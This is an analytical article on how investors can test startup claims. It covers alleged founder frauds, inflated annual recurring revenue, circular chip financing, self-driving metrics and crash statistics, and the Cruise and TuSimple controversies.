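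Prosecutors allege that the founder, Alexander Beckman, hid the gap with fake audit reports in the names of two reputable accounting firms and more than a dozen fake bank statements. In June 2024 a GameOn director asked to see a statement directly from the bank. Before the visit, Beckman's wife, Valerie Lau Beckman, a lawyer, allegedly took a fake one to the branch and asked an employee to keep it in an envelope for her husband, who picked it up with the director. It showed more than $13 million, but the true balance was $25.93. The director had sensibly insisted on going to the bank, but also needed to see a bank employee print the statement from the bank's own system.

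Joonko offered to use AI to find job candidates from under-represented backgrounds. Its founder, Ilit Raz, allegedly claimed more than 100 customers, including some of the largest American companies, and supplied invented testimonials from several. When a suspicious investor asked for bank records in 2023, Raz emailed a forged statement showing an average balance above $5 million, then purchase orders with forged signatures, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Founder And Former CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Company Charged With Securities Fraud*. The SEC (2024), whose enforcement director called the case "an old school fraud using new school buzzwords", alleges that Raz admitted the forgeries when the investor confronted her.

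### Annual recurring revenue from one good month

Startups can quote inflated revenue without forging documents, because no accounting standard defines annual recurring revenue (ARR) and auditors don't normally check it. Founders usually multiply one month's subscription income by 12, but they disagree about what counts as subscription income and sometimes choose a definition that raises the figure.

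Suppose an AI startup takes in $500,000 in December. Of that, $150,000 comes from customers on yearly contracts and $200,000 from pilots, trial projects that the customer can cancel at any time. The other $150,000 is a one-time fee for setting up a large client's system. The startup has also signed contracts worth $250,000 a month that begin next summer.

| What the founder counts | Monthly amount | Reported ARR |
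|---|---|---|
| Yearly contracts only | $150,000 | $1.8 million |
| Yearly contracts and pilots | $350,000 | $4.2 million |
| Everything received in December | $500,000 | $6 million |
| December plus contracts that haven't begun | $750,000 | $9 million |

At 20 times ARR, the same company is worth $36 million or $180 million, depending on whether its ARR is counted as $1.8 million or $9 million. If customers who provide 40% of the pilot income sign up for a year, the startup will collect $230,000 a month from its current customers, or about $2.8 million over the year.

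Leaving pilots out of annual recurring revenue (ARR) makes a young company look smaller than it is, since most of its customers will start with one. Contracts that haven't begun, which founders report as "contracted" ARR, are a useful guide to next year's revenue if the customers can't back out and the product is ready for them. Counting setup fees is harder to defend, because they won't recur.

A founder who shows investors this whole table has told the truth, whichever figure goes in the headline. Calling the $6 million "recurring subscription revenue" would be false, because it includes a one-time fee. Many pitch decks fall between these two cases, showing one large number with or without a footnote. An investor who never asks how the founder calculated that number may have a weak complaint later, especially if the answer was in the files the company shared.

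The law is clearer when the figure itself is false. The SEC (2024) alleges that Baba Nadimpalli, co-founder of the business-software startup SKAEL, lied to investors by claiming that the company had more than $2 million in annual recurring revenue at the end of 2020 and $7 million at the end of 2021. Prosecutors also charged him with fraud, and he had raised over $40 million (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Founder And Former CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Start-Up SKAEL Charged*).

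Companies can also get into trouble over sales they only expect to make. In August 2026 the SEC filed a settled case alleging that the startup GenesisAI and its founder misrepresented projected revenue, the company's valuation and existing customer demand (SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026)).

### Suppliers that invest in their own customers

The biggest companies in AI now make deals that at first look like the round trip between A and B. A chipmaker buys shares in an AI laboratory, and the laboratory spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. Critics call this circular financing. PYMNTS's *SEC’s AI Disclosure Scrutiny Meets Growing Unease Over Infrastructure Financing* (2026), a report from November, lists it alongside data center spending as a source of concern while the SEC examines what AI companies disclose.

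Suppose the chipmaker buys $5 billion of shares in the laboratory, which spends the money on chips that cost $1.5 billion to make. The chipmaker's revenue rises by $5 billion and its profit by $3.5 billion, although it has $1.5 billion less cash than before. If the laboratory later fails and the shares become worthless, the chipmaker must record a $5 billion loss. Over the whole period it has lost $1.5 billion, the cost of the chips it in effect gave away, even though its accounts showed higher profit in the first year.

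The deals can also make the industry look bigger than it is. If the laboratory rents computing power from a cloud company, which then buys the chips, the chipmaker's $5 billion counts as revenue for both the cloud company and the chipmaker. Adding up "AI revenue" across the industry would then give $10 billion, none of it from a customer outside the deal.

The practice has a good defense. The laboratory gets chips it uses, and the chipmaker gets shares that may be worth far more than it paid, whereas A and B bought things they didn't want. Suppliers have long financed their customers, as carmakers do when they lend to car buyers. A chipmaker may also be unusually good at judging which laboratories will succeed. If it can sell every chip it makes, it has little need to fund extra demand, so the investment mostly determines which customer gets the chips. And when both companies announce the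 deal, investors can adjust for it.

But disclosure doesn't remove the risk. In the late 1990s, Lucent and other makers of telephone equipment lent new phone companies the money to buy it. When many of those customers went bankrupt, the manufacturers lost the loans and future sales. A chipmaker that owns shares in its customers is exposed in the same way, because a slump in AI would hurt both its sales and its investments.

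When a chip supplier invests in a laboratory that buys its chips, the most important factor is how much money the laboratory gets from elsewhere. A laboratory that earns $4 billion from its users and gets $1 billion from its chip supplier could probably keep buying chips, somewhat more slowly, if the supplier stopped investing. A laboratory with no sales depends entirely on its investors. Safe Superintelligence had no product when Nvidia invested this summer, so any money it then spent on Nvidia's chips came from its backers, including Nvidia. Thinking Machines at least has a model to offer companies, though Nvidia was reportedly ready to supply half of its new funding round.

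## How to measure whether a car drives itself

Automation is harder to measure in a car than in a shopping app, where an investor can count the orders that no person touched. A person can help a car from the driver's seat, from another vehicle or from an office in a different state. Road deaths, the outcome people care about most, are so rare that a startup can run its cars for years without learning whether they kill fewer people than human drivers do. Companies therefore publish other numbers, such as miles driven, takeovers by test drivers and crash counts, all of which can look good for reasons that have little to do with the software.

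### Who watches the road

The SAE scale runs from 0 to 5. At Level 2 the software steers and controls the speed, but a person must watch the road constantly and is still the driver. At Level 3 the software watches the road in certain conditions, and the person may look away but must take over when the car signals. At Level 4 the car drives itself only in certain places and conditions, but nobody has to be ready to take over, so it must bring itself to a safe stop if something fails. Level 5 would remove those limits on place and conditions.

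The SAE scale describes who does which part of the driving, not how well the car drives. A company assigns its own level based on what it designed the system to do. A bad Level 4 car can crash more often than a Level 2 car with an alert driver.

Legal responsibility roughly follows who or what is watching the road. If a Level 2 car runs a red light, the police ticket the person behind the wheel. If a car with nobody inside runs one in California, an officer can, since July 2026, issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, which must forward it to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within 72 hours, according to the DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026). Courts and state laws, not SAE, decide who pays after a crash. Level 3 crashes are harder to settle because the answer may depend on whether the car alerted the driver to take over in time.

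### What "driverless" can mean

Companies developing a Level 4 car can keep a person involved in several ways, some of which a passenger or journalist can't see.

| Arrangement | Where the person is | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | In the driver's seat | Take the wheel at once |
| Safety monitor | Usually in the passenger seat | Stop the car |
| Chase car | In a vehicle following behind | Stop the car by radio, or reach it within seconds |
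| Remote driver | In an office | Steer and brake over a network |
| Remote assistant | In an office | Answer the car's questions while the software keeps driving |

A company could call any of these cars except the first "driverless" without saying anything literally false. "Unsupervised" is just as loose. Tesla announced in September 2026 that its robotaxis had passed one million unsupervised miles, and *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that the term meant no monitor sat in the car. That definition doesn't by itself rule out a chase car or a person watching the cameras.

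Remote assistance is the arrangement most compatible with a car that really drives itself. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, uses it, and says on its safety website that an outside audit found the program in line with industry practice and the cars autonomous. When a Waymo reaches a confusing set of traffic cones, a remote worker can tell it which lane is open, and the car then drives through by itself. If the worker were steering, the car would be remote-controlled and the company would still be paying a driver.

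### Miles driven and takeovers per mile

Mileage is easy to inflate. A company can add supervised miles to driverless ones, count simulated miles, or send its cars around the same quiet loop at night. Even when driverless miles are reported accurately, investors may overestimate the revenue they bring in, because cars also drive empty to reach the next customer or to charge. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites California data showing that nearly half of Waymo's miles in the third quarter of 2026 carried no passenger.

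For about a decade the best-known measure was disengagements per mile. A disengagement occurs when a human takes over during testing or the self-driving system switches off, and California required every company with a testing permit to report them once a year. The last reports cover more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025. Journalists and investors used the reports to compare companies, although the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), which announced the last set, warned that they "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

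Companies can improve the number without improving the car. They reported takeovers caused by a technical failure or a safety concern, so someone had to decide whether the driver took over out of concern or to get back to the depot. They did not have to report testing on private roads or in other states, or any testing of a system below Level 3. A company could therefore do its hardest driving in Nevada and leave it out of its report. It might also hint to its test drivers that they should wait a little longer before taking over, which would be dangerous.

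The choice of roads matters most. Suppose a car needs a takeover every 10,000 miles in the suburbs and every 500 miles downtown. If 90% of its testing is suburban, it averages about 3,400 miles per takeover. If the company splits its testing evenly between the two, the average drops to about 950, although the software is the same.

The record of Nuro, which supplies technology for a robotaxi service with Uber, is hard to interpret. Its average fell from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025, and it also drove less, according to the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, which treats the fall as evidence that the technology is unproven. That may be right, but Nuro might also have moved to harder streets to prepare for the launch, in which case better testing lowered the average. An investor could find out by asking for the disengagements sorted by road type.

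Once a company had a deployment permit, which allows commercial service, it also no longer had to report disengagements for that service, so the reports stopped when its claims became most interesting. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and September 2025, according to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators.

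California abolished the reports in April 2026, years after Hawkins described the general dissatisfaction with them in *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports*. Companies must now report total miles, system failures, and "immobilizations", when a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to fetch it or drive it away. All three requirements apply to commercial services as well as tests, though the details depend on the permit. Companies that are still testing must also report hard braking on faster roads.

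I think these are better measures, mostly because it's harder to dispute whether a car got stuck. But the company still writes the report, and a car that waits ten minutes for a remote assistant's advice and then drives off doesn't count as immobilized.

### Crash reports

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles since 2021. The Assembly briefing counts 927 reports in the 12 months before June 2026. The reports cover almost any contact that causes damage or injury, including very light bumps. In 41% of the collisions Waymo reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour.

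Human drivers rarely report minor bumps. NHTSA estimates that 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of crashes that injure someone are not reported to police. Comparing every robotaxi scrape with police counts of human crashes therefore makes robotaxis look worse than they are.

A company can also make its record look better than it is. It can quote a raw crash count, which will be small if it has few cars. It can describe an injury as minor at first and never update the report, or leave out details, as Cruise did after its car dragged a pedestrian. Crash data also don't capture some problems that bother people, such as a robotaxi blocking a fire engine for 20 minutes without touching it.

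### Remote interventions per mile

How often a car needs help from remote staff is probably the most useful number for judging a robotaxi business, and it is the least public. California's new list of required reports doesn't include it, and Waymo's website cites the audit rather than a rate when addressing whether its cars are really autonomous.

A company that published an intervention rate would have to define an intervention, and could choose a definition as narrow as Presto's, which left out the agents abroad. For instance, it could count only its cars' requests for help and ignore the times a person watching the video acts first.

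Suppose cars average 20 miles an hour and ask for help every 100 miles, or once every five hours. If each request takes two minutes, one assistant could in theory serve 150 cars. A company that pays people to watch every car all the time could also truthfully report one request per 100 miles, while employing about as many people as a taxi firm. So an investor should ask how many cars are on the road per remote worker on shift, and check the answer against the payroll.

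### How many miles without a death prove anything

A startup may say that its cars have driven a million miles without killing anyone. To judge how much that shows about safety, suppose a fleet kills F people per mile. The chance of driving one mile without a death is 1 − F, so the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)^n. When F is tiny, that is almost exactly e^(−Fn), where e is about 2.718.

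Now find the distance at which a fleet with death rate F would have only a 5% chance of a clean record. Setting e^(−Fn) equal to 0.05 gives

miles needed = −ln(0.05) / F ≈ 3 / F

If a fleet drives this far without a death, we can conclude with 95% confidence that its death rate is below F. If the rate were F, the fleet would have only a 1-in-20 chance of driving this far without a death.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied this calculation to the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

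The US rate has changed a little. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* puts it at 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which raises the requirement to 294 million miles. The whole-year figure will probably be higher, since the rate was 1.05 in the first half of 2025 but 1.10 for all of that year, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026). At 1.10 the requirement is 272 million. (Safer human drivers make the test harder to pass, because the fleet has to beat a lower rate.)

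For one million miles, the same formula run backwards gives an upper limit of 3 deaths per million miles. That is about 275 times the rate RAND used and 294 times the rate for early 2026. A clean million miles rules out only a fleet hundreds of times deadlier than ordinary drivers. This table uses the rate of 1.02:

| Fleet's death rate, compared with US drivers | Chance of no death in 1 million miles | In 100 million | In 294 million |
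|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 99.5% | 60% | 22% |
| The same | 99% | 36% | 5% |
| 10 times as high | 90% | 0.004% | almost 0 |
| 100 times as high | 36% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

A fleet with ten times the death rate of human drivers would still have a 90% chance of driving its first million miles without a death. Tesla's million unsupervised miles are therefore weak evidence about its death rate, and the same would be true of any other company with that mileage.

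The zero-failure bound requires the fewest miles because it assumes no deaths. After one death, the fleet would need 465 million miles to make the same claim at the 2026 rate, and after two it would need 617 million. Showing that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers, when it really is 20% safer, takes about 5 billion miles. Measuring its death rate to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles, which RAND's 100 cars would need 400 years to drive.

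*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) argues that estimates of billions of miles rely on a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when there are few crashes, and proposes a method for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes. I don't think this changes the conclusion for a startup. The zero-failure bound doesn't use that approximation, and hundreds of millions of miles is still far more than a startup can drive before it has to raise money.

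Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe through test driving alone before selling them, and would need other methods. Waymo tried one by reconstructing fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulating each with its own software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software doesn't repeat the human mistakes that cause fatal crashes now. However, the test can't show what new mistakes the software makes, and Waymo ran the simulation itself.

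Regulators don't demand statistical proof either. California's 2026 rules require 50,000 miles with a safety driver before a company can test a car of ordinary weight without one. That shows the company has some experience, but an average human driver could easily drive that far without hurting anyone.

### Why commoner crashes give an answer sooner

The same formula works for any kind of crash, and more common crashes require fewer miles. The first three rows below use Waymo's estimates of the crash rates for human drivers on surface streets in the areas where it operates. The last row uses the national rate for all roads.

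| Event | Human rate per million miles | Miles without one needed to beat that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Crash that sets off an airbag | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death | 0.0102 | 294 million |

A million miles without an injury crash would be real evidence, but a million miles without a death would be almost none. By early 2023, Waymo had driven its first million miles with no human driver in the car, and it reported two collisions of the kind people would typically report to the police (Waymo 2023). A company announcing its first million miles today could publish its own count of such collisions.

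Insurance claims also give some indication of fault, which crash counts ignore, because a claim against a car's insurer usually means someone thinks that car was to blame. The reinsurance company Swiss Re worked with Waymo on two studies. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property-damage claims than human drivers and no bodily-injury claims. Over 25 million miles, it had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims. Compared with drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

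Comparing a robotaxi with human drivers on similar roads matters as much as counting enough crashes. In Waymo's benchmarks, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but only 1.95 in Phoenix. A robotaxi with two injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix would be no better than the local drivers, but its maker could quote the San Francisco rate and claim it is 70% safer.

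Comparing crash rates can also be misleading if they use different units. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles driven, but 3.3 vehicles in crashes per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A robotaxi company counts its own vehicles in crashes, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. Comparing it with 1.9 would make a robotaxi that crashes as often as the average human driver look almost twice as dangerous.

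### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo publishes the fullest safety record of any robotaxi company. Through June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its crash data come from the reports it files with NHTSA, which outsiders can look up. It compares them with a human crash rate based on state records of police-reported crashes and miles driven in the same counties, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to police.

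The counts below follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes.

| Outcome | Crashes expected of human drivers over the same distance | Waymo's crashes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |

Waymo's crash figures include crashes that were somebody else's fault. Intersections account for the largest share of the injury crashes avoided, with 15 for Waymo against an expected 404. The percentage reduction is smallest for rear-end crashes, with 88 against an expected 169, and these make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Many are presumably human drivers hitting a Waymo from behind, though a robotaxi that brakes for no good reason can help cause such a crash.

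Three serious crashes is a small number, so allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, which is still large. The result has also barely changed as the mileage has grown. Hawkins reports 92% at 170 million miles in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, and Quartz (2026) reports 94% at over 220 million.

Critics' objections vary a lot in strength. Some safety advocates told Hawkins that the data are incomplete. Waymo's employees did most of the analysis, although journals have peer-reviewed the method and anyone can download the data. The correction for unreported injuries favors Waymo, but removing it would only cut the reduction in injury crashes from 82% to about 74%. Empty cars also help Waymo's results because they have nobody inside to injure. But airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set them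 off fell by the same 82%.

The benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober drivers cover. That's reasonable, but it means the figures don't show that a Waymo is safer than a careful, sober driver in a new car. The Swiss Re comparison with newer cars partly addresses this.

The most serious limits concern where the cars drive. Quartz reports that analysts have pointed to Waymo's reliance on city roads it has mapped in advance. The comparison covers only surface streets, because Waymo has too few freeway miles. *No Mo' Waymo on California Freeways CA DMV Bans Waymo Fwy Driving* (Walford, 2026) reports that the California DMV banned Waymo's cars from every freeway in the state in November 2026, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" after robotaxis drove into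 an active construction closure in the Bay Area. Waymo's published figures would not reveal a dangerous flaw on freeways, even if its record on city streets were excellent. The five areas also get no appreciable snow, but Waymo has since opened in Denver, which does.

Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to reach a conclusion about deaths. Its total is very close to RAND's threshold of 275 million miles, but that threshold applies only to a fleet with no deaths, and it uses a national death rate that includes freeways and country roads. The Assembly briefing counts two deaths reported to NHTSA since 2021 across all automated vehicle companies.

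I find the evidence very strong that Waymo's cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do on the streets where they have driven most. An 82% reduction based on more than 180 crashes isn't luck, and none of the objections comes close to explaining the difference. This evidence doesn't show how much human help the cars need or whether the service makes money.

### Why an empty driver's seat is stronger evidence than a video

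A company with a bad self-driving system can still make a good video by filming for another day, but the system becomes very expensive once the company removes the safety driver and accepts responsibility for crashes.

Suppose a car would have an injury crash every 5,000 miles if nobody took over, and each crash costs the company $100,000. With a safety driver, the company pays a wage and the public sees few crashes. Over a million miles without one, it would have 200 crashes and pay $20 million. At Waymo's published rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, it would pay about $67,000. A company with the worse car therefore can't afford to run without safety drivers for long, and it knows this better than any investor.

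In June 2026, 36 companies had permission to test self-driving cars in California with a driver, but only six had received permission to test without one.

An empty driver's seat can still mislead. A company can keep the risk small by running a handful of cars on a few easy streets or keeping a chase car behind each one. A startup that is almost out of money has little to lose from a lawsuit and may gamble. So it helps to know who insures the cars and on what terms, since the insurer loses money if it underestimates the risk. Laws that limit liability would also make the empty seat less informative, and Consumer Watchdog has criticized Uber's proposed liability rules because they would let the company deploy unproven technology. Other laws give companies more to lose. IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reports that under a new California law, robotaxi operators can face fines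 of up to $10,000 when a car obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes.

### Who carries passengers with nobody in the car

As of late 2026, Waymo has by far the largest driverless service in the United States. In September it opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing it to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It completed 1.53 million driverless rides in California that month, about 51,000 a day. In late October it was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage across five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). The freeway ban, which applies only in California, took effect two weeks later.

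Tesla now also carries passengers with nobody else in the car, which it promised for most of a decade before doing it. As late as August, Bonk (2026) wrote in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the Austin fleet only appeared to be operating without people on board. Tesla opened the service in Fort Worth on November 2, and *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists seven cities with no safety monitor: Austin, Dallas, Houston, Fort Worth, Miami, Orlando and Tampa.

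Another Chinese report, 界面新闻's *特斯拉无人驾驶网约车服务已在美国8个城市运营* (2026), counts eight "driverless" cities because it includes California. Tesla's California service isn't on the list of places without a monitor, so the count presumably combines rides with and without monitors.

Tesla's driverless service grew from 380,000 unsupervised miles in late July to more than a million by September 3. Waymo's total is still at least a hundred times larger than any Tesla has announced. Dow (2026) reports in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that Tesla says it may deliver its Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel, to private buyers by the end of the year, though they wouldn't be able to use it yet.

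Amazon's Zoox opened a free service in Las Vegas in 2025, using a vehicle without a steering wheel. By that year, Baidu's Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide were selling rides in China in cars with nobody at the wheel.

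## Self-driving companies whose claims were challenged

Cruise's history makes it harder to treat an empty driver's seat as strong evidence that a company's claims are reliable. In 2022 it became the first company to charge for rides in San Francisco with no human driver in the car, ahead of Waymo. In October 2023 California suspended its permits, partly because of how it had described a crash.

TuSimple, which developed self-driving trucks, and Tesla have also faced challenges over what they told investors or customers. All three companies had real technology. The disputes are about how safe it was, how much human help it needed, and what the companies left out.

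### Cruise and its remote staff

GM bought Cruise in 2016 in a deal that valued the startup, which had about 40 engineers, at $1 billion. In August 2022, GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, told Fortune, "We're actually charging for rides and there is no driver." By 2023 Cruise had nearly 4,000 employees and was publicly aiming for $1 billion in revenue by 2025. By spring 2024, GM had put in more than $10 billion.

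That was true of the car, but it left out a control room in Scottsdale, Arizona. The Fortune article *In a single night* (Mathews, 2024) describes staff there who monitored the fleet around the clock and suggested routes when a car got stuck. Former employees disagreed about whether the cars were ready. One said they were not and described cars freezing in the middle of four-way stops. Another said Cruise had tested them thoroughly, with billions of simulated miles and tens of thousands of miles with human drivers.

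In November 2023, after Cruise had taken its cars off the road, the New York Times reported that workers intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles and that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers per vehicle. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's co-founder and chief executive, replied on Hacker News that the cars received remote assistance 2–4% of the time. A spokesperson then said that a remote assistance session typically occurred every four to five miles, that one adviser covered 15 to 20 cars, and that advisers gave directions but did not steer, according to Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles*. Teslarati reported that Vogt also said the Times had counted every session a car opened, including many that the car resolved before a person looked.

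The two staffing figures can both be right. Advisers worked four ten-hour shifts a week, so keeping one seat filled for all 168 hours of the week takes 4.2 people. With one seat for every 15 to 20 cars, Cruise needed 0.21 to 0.28 advisers per car. The Times's figure is at least five times higher, so most of the workers it counted were probably doing other jobs, such as customer service and roadside dispatch. An investor who heard only Cruise's figure would have badly underestimated labor costs, while the Times's figure alone might have led them to conclude that people were driving the cars.

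Philip Koopman, an engineer who specializes in self-driving car safety, argues in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* that the news should not have been a scandal, since other companies also use remote staff, and with good reason. But he thinks these workers are drivers in practice, whatever their employers call them.

Other companies have since been less open than Cruise. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox how often their remote staff step in. All seven refused to say, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Tesla did disclose that its remote staff can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. Every company said its software would ignore dangerous advice, but federal investigators found that a Waymo had illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker gave it incorrect information.

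### The crash of October 2, 2023

At about 9:30 p.m., a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman crossing a street in downtown San Francisco, threw her into the path of a Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

Engineers from Exponent, a consulting firm Cruise hired, found that the car had tracked both the woman and the Nissan correctly before the crash. But its software classified the impact as a side collision, so the car tried to pull over when it should have made an emergency stop. An error in its map also kept it from recognizing that it was already in the outermost lane. A human driver might also have hit the woman, but few would have kept driving afterward.

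Cruise's first press statement left out the dragging because its staff didn't yet know about it. By the next morning they had the full video, and more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. Vogt and the head of communications decided not to correct the statement. The head of communications wrote in an internal message, "We have no obligation to share anything with the press."

Accounts differ on what Cruise told the California DMV that day. According to the DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video Cruise showed its officials ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise didn't mention any further movement. The department learned about the dragging from another agency and received the full video on October 13. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that Cruise had played or tried to play the full video in each of its meetings with officials. In three of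 them, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing all of it. Nobody described the dragging aloud because Cruise had planned to let the "video speak for itself".

Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 people and found no proof that Cruise meant to deceive regulators in those meetings. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward government, according to the summary Cruise published. Cruise paid for the investigation, and some evidence was unavailable. Cruise had laid off two of the remote operators before the lawyers sought to interview them.

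The written reports are much harder to excuse, because a bad connection can't explain what they left out. NHTSA requires them to describe what happened before, during and after a crash. Cruise filed one the afternoon after the crash that didn't mention the dragging. It gave the agency the full video that same day, which is the best evidence that it wasn't trying to hide the facts. But another report it sent ten days after the crash still left out the dragging.

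### Penalties for Cruise, and GM's exit

California acted first. Three weeks after the crash, on the same day Barra had promoted Cruise's expansion plans to analysts, the state suspended Cruise's permission to carry passengers and to test without a driver. Cruise could still test with someone at the wheel, according to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023).

| Authority | What it objected to | Result |
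|---|---|---|
| California DMV, October 2023 | Unsafe cars, and misrepresented safety information | Driverless permits suspended |
| California Public Utilities Commission, June 2024 | No full account of the crash for 15 days | $112,500 |
| NHTSA, September 2024 | Two reports that left out the dragging | $1.5 million and closer oversight |
| US Attorney in San Francisco, November 2024 | A false record meant to influence a federal investigation | $500,000 and a three-year agreement |

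The utilities commission fined Cruise the maximum of $7,500 a day (Claims Journal, 2024). Cruise had first offered $75,000, according to IoT World Today's *Cruise Fined $112,500 for Self-Driving Taxi Accident Response*. NHTSA also noted that Cruise had to add details to its reports on four other crashes. The criminal case ended in a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file a charge but do not pursue it as long as the company keeps its promises. Cruise accepted responsibility for the charge and received credit for cooperating, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

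That admission goes further than Quinn Emanuel's finding of no proven intent, but the two don't necessarily conflict, because the law firm's finding was about the spoken briefings and the charge was about the written report.

The government penalties total about $2.1 million, a tiny fraction of GM's investment. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update, according to Fortune (2024), and grounded them nationwide. Vogt resigned, nine other people left over the company's response, and GM cut about 900 jobs and reduced Cruise's annual budget by $1 billion. Cruise also reportedly paid the injured woman between $8 million and $12 million.

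Mathews wrote that GM executives abruptly changed course after saying for more than a year that Cruise's robotaxis would return. On December 10, 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding them. GM (2024) cited the time and money needed to expand the service and an increasingly competitive market, and expected to save more than $1 billion a year. In February 2025, Cruise laid off half of its remaining staff, according to NBC New York.

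It is unclear how much the crash influenced GM's decision. GM's statement didn't mention the crash, and the reasons it gave would also have applied to a robotaxi business with a clean safety record. But Cruise had carried no paying passengers for 14 months while Waymo kept expanding, so the crash and Cruise's handling of it had helped make the market "increasingly competitive" for Cruise.

GM is still pursuing self-driving technology. *GM expands ‘eyes-off’ autonomous driving plans to pickups and SUVs* (Compton, 2026) describes its plans for private vehicles whose drivers can look away from the road. GM's chief product officer, Sterling Anderson, expects that work to lead back to robotaxis, according to *GM says its self-driving cars will eventually double as robotaxis* (Popa, 2026). Law360's *Cruise Says GM Investors Can't Pursue Robotaxi Fraud Suit* reports that investors are still suing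 over what Cruise said about its cars' abilities, and that Cruise is opposing their bid to sue as a class.

### TuSimple and its Chinese sister company

TuSimple, founded in San Diego in 2015, developed software to drive heavy trucks on highways. It said it had completed several runs with nobody on board, along an 80-mile route it had mapped in advance between Tucson and Phoenix. In April 2021 it went public at $40 a share, raising $1.35 billion at a valuation of nearly $8.5 billion.

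A year later one of TuSimple's trucks, with people on board, crashed on an Arizona freeway. The Wall Street Journal reported the crash in August 2022, along with concerns among analysts and employees that TuSimple was rushing and putting the public at risk. TuSimple blamed human error, saying that someone in the cab had not restarted the system properly, so the truck followed an outdated steering command. Outside engineers found that explanation misleading, since a safe system should not act on an old command even after a human error.

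The other dispute was about Hydron, a startup working on self-driving hydrogen trucks, mostly in China. Its founder, Mo Chen, also co-founded TuSimple. On October 31, 2022, TuSimple fired its chief executive and other co-founder, Xiaodi Hou, after an internal investigation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California self-driving truck firm TuSimple fires CEO over dealings with China*, TuSimple disclosed that its employees had spent paid hours working for Hydron in 2021 without the board's knowledge or approval. It also shared confidential information with Hydron in 2022, before the two signed a nondisclosure agreement. Hou denied any wrongdoing and called the board's conclusions "questionable at best".

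TuSimple valued the paid hours at less than $300,000, a trivial amount for a company that had raised over a billion dollars. But the dealings mattered because TuSimple had signed a national security agreement with the US government that required it to control access to its technology, and because its investors were paying for that technology. The Journal reported that the FBI, the SEC and the federal committee that reviews foreign investment were all looking into them. TuSimple's shares fell 46% in a day, leaving the company worth $770 million.

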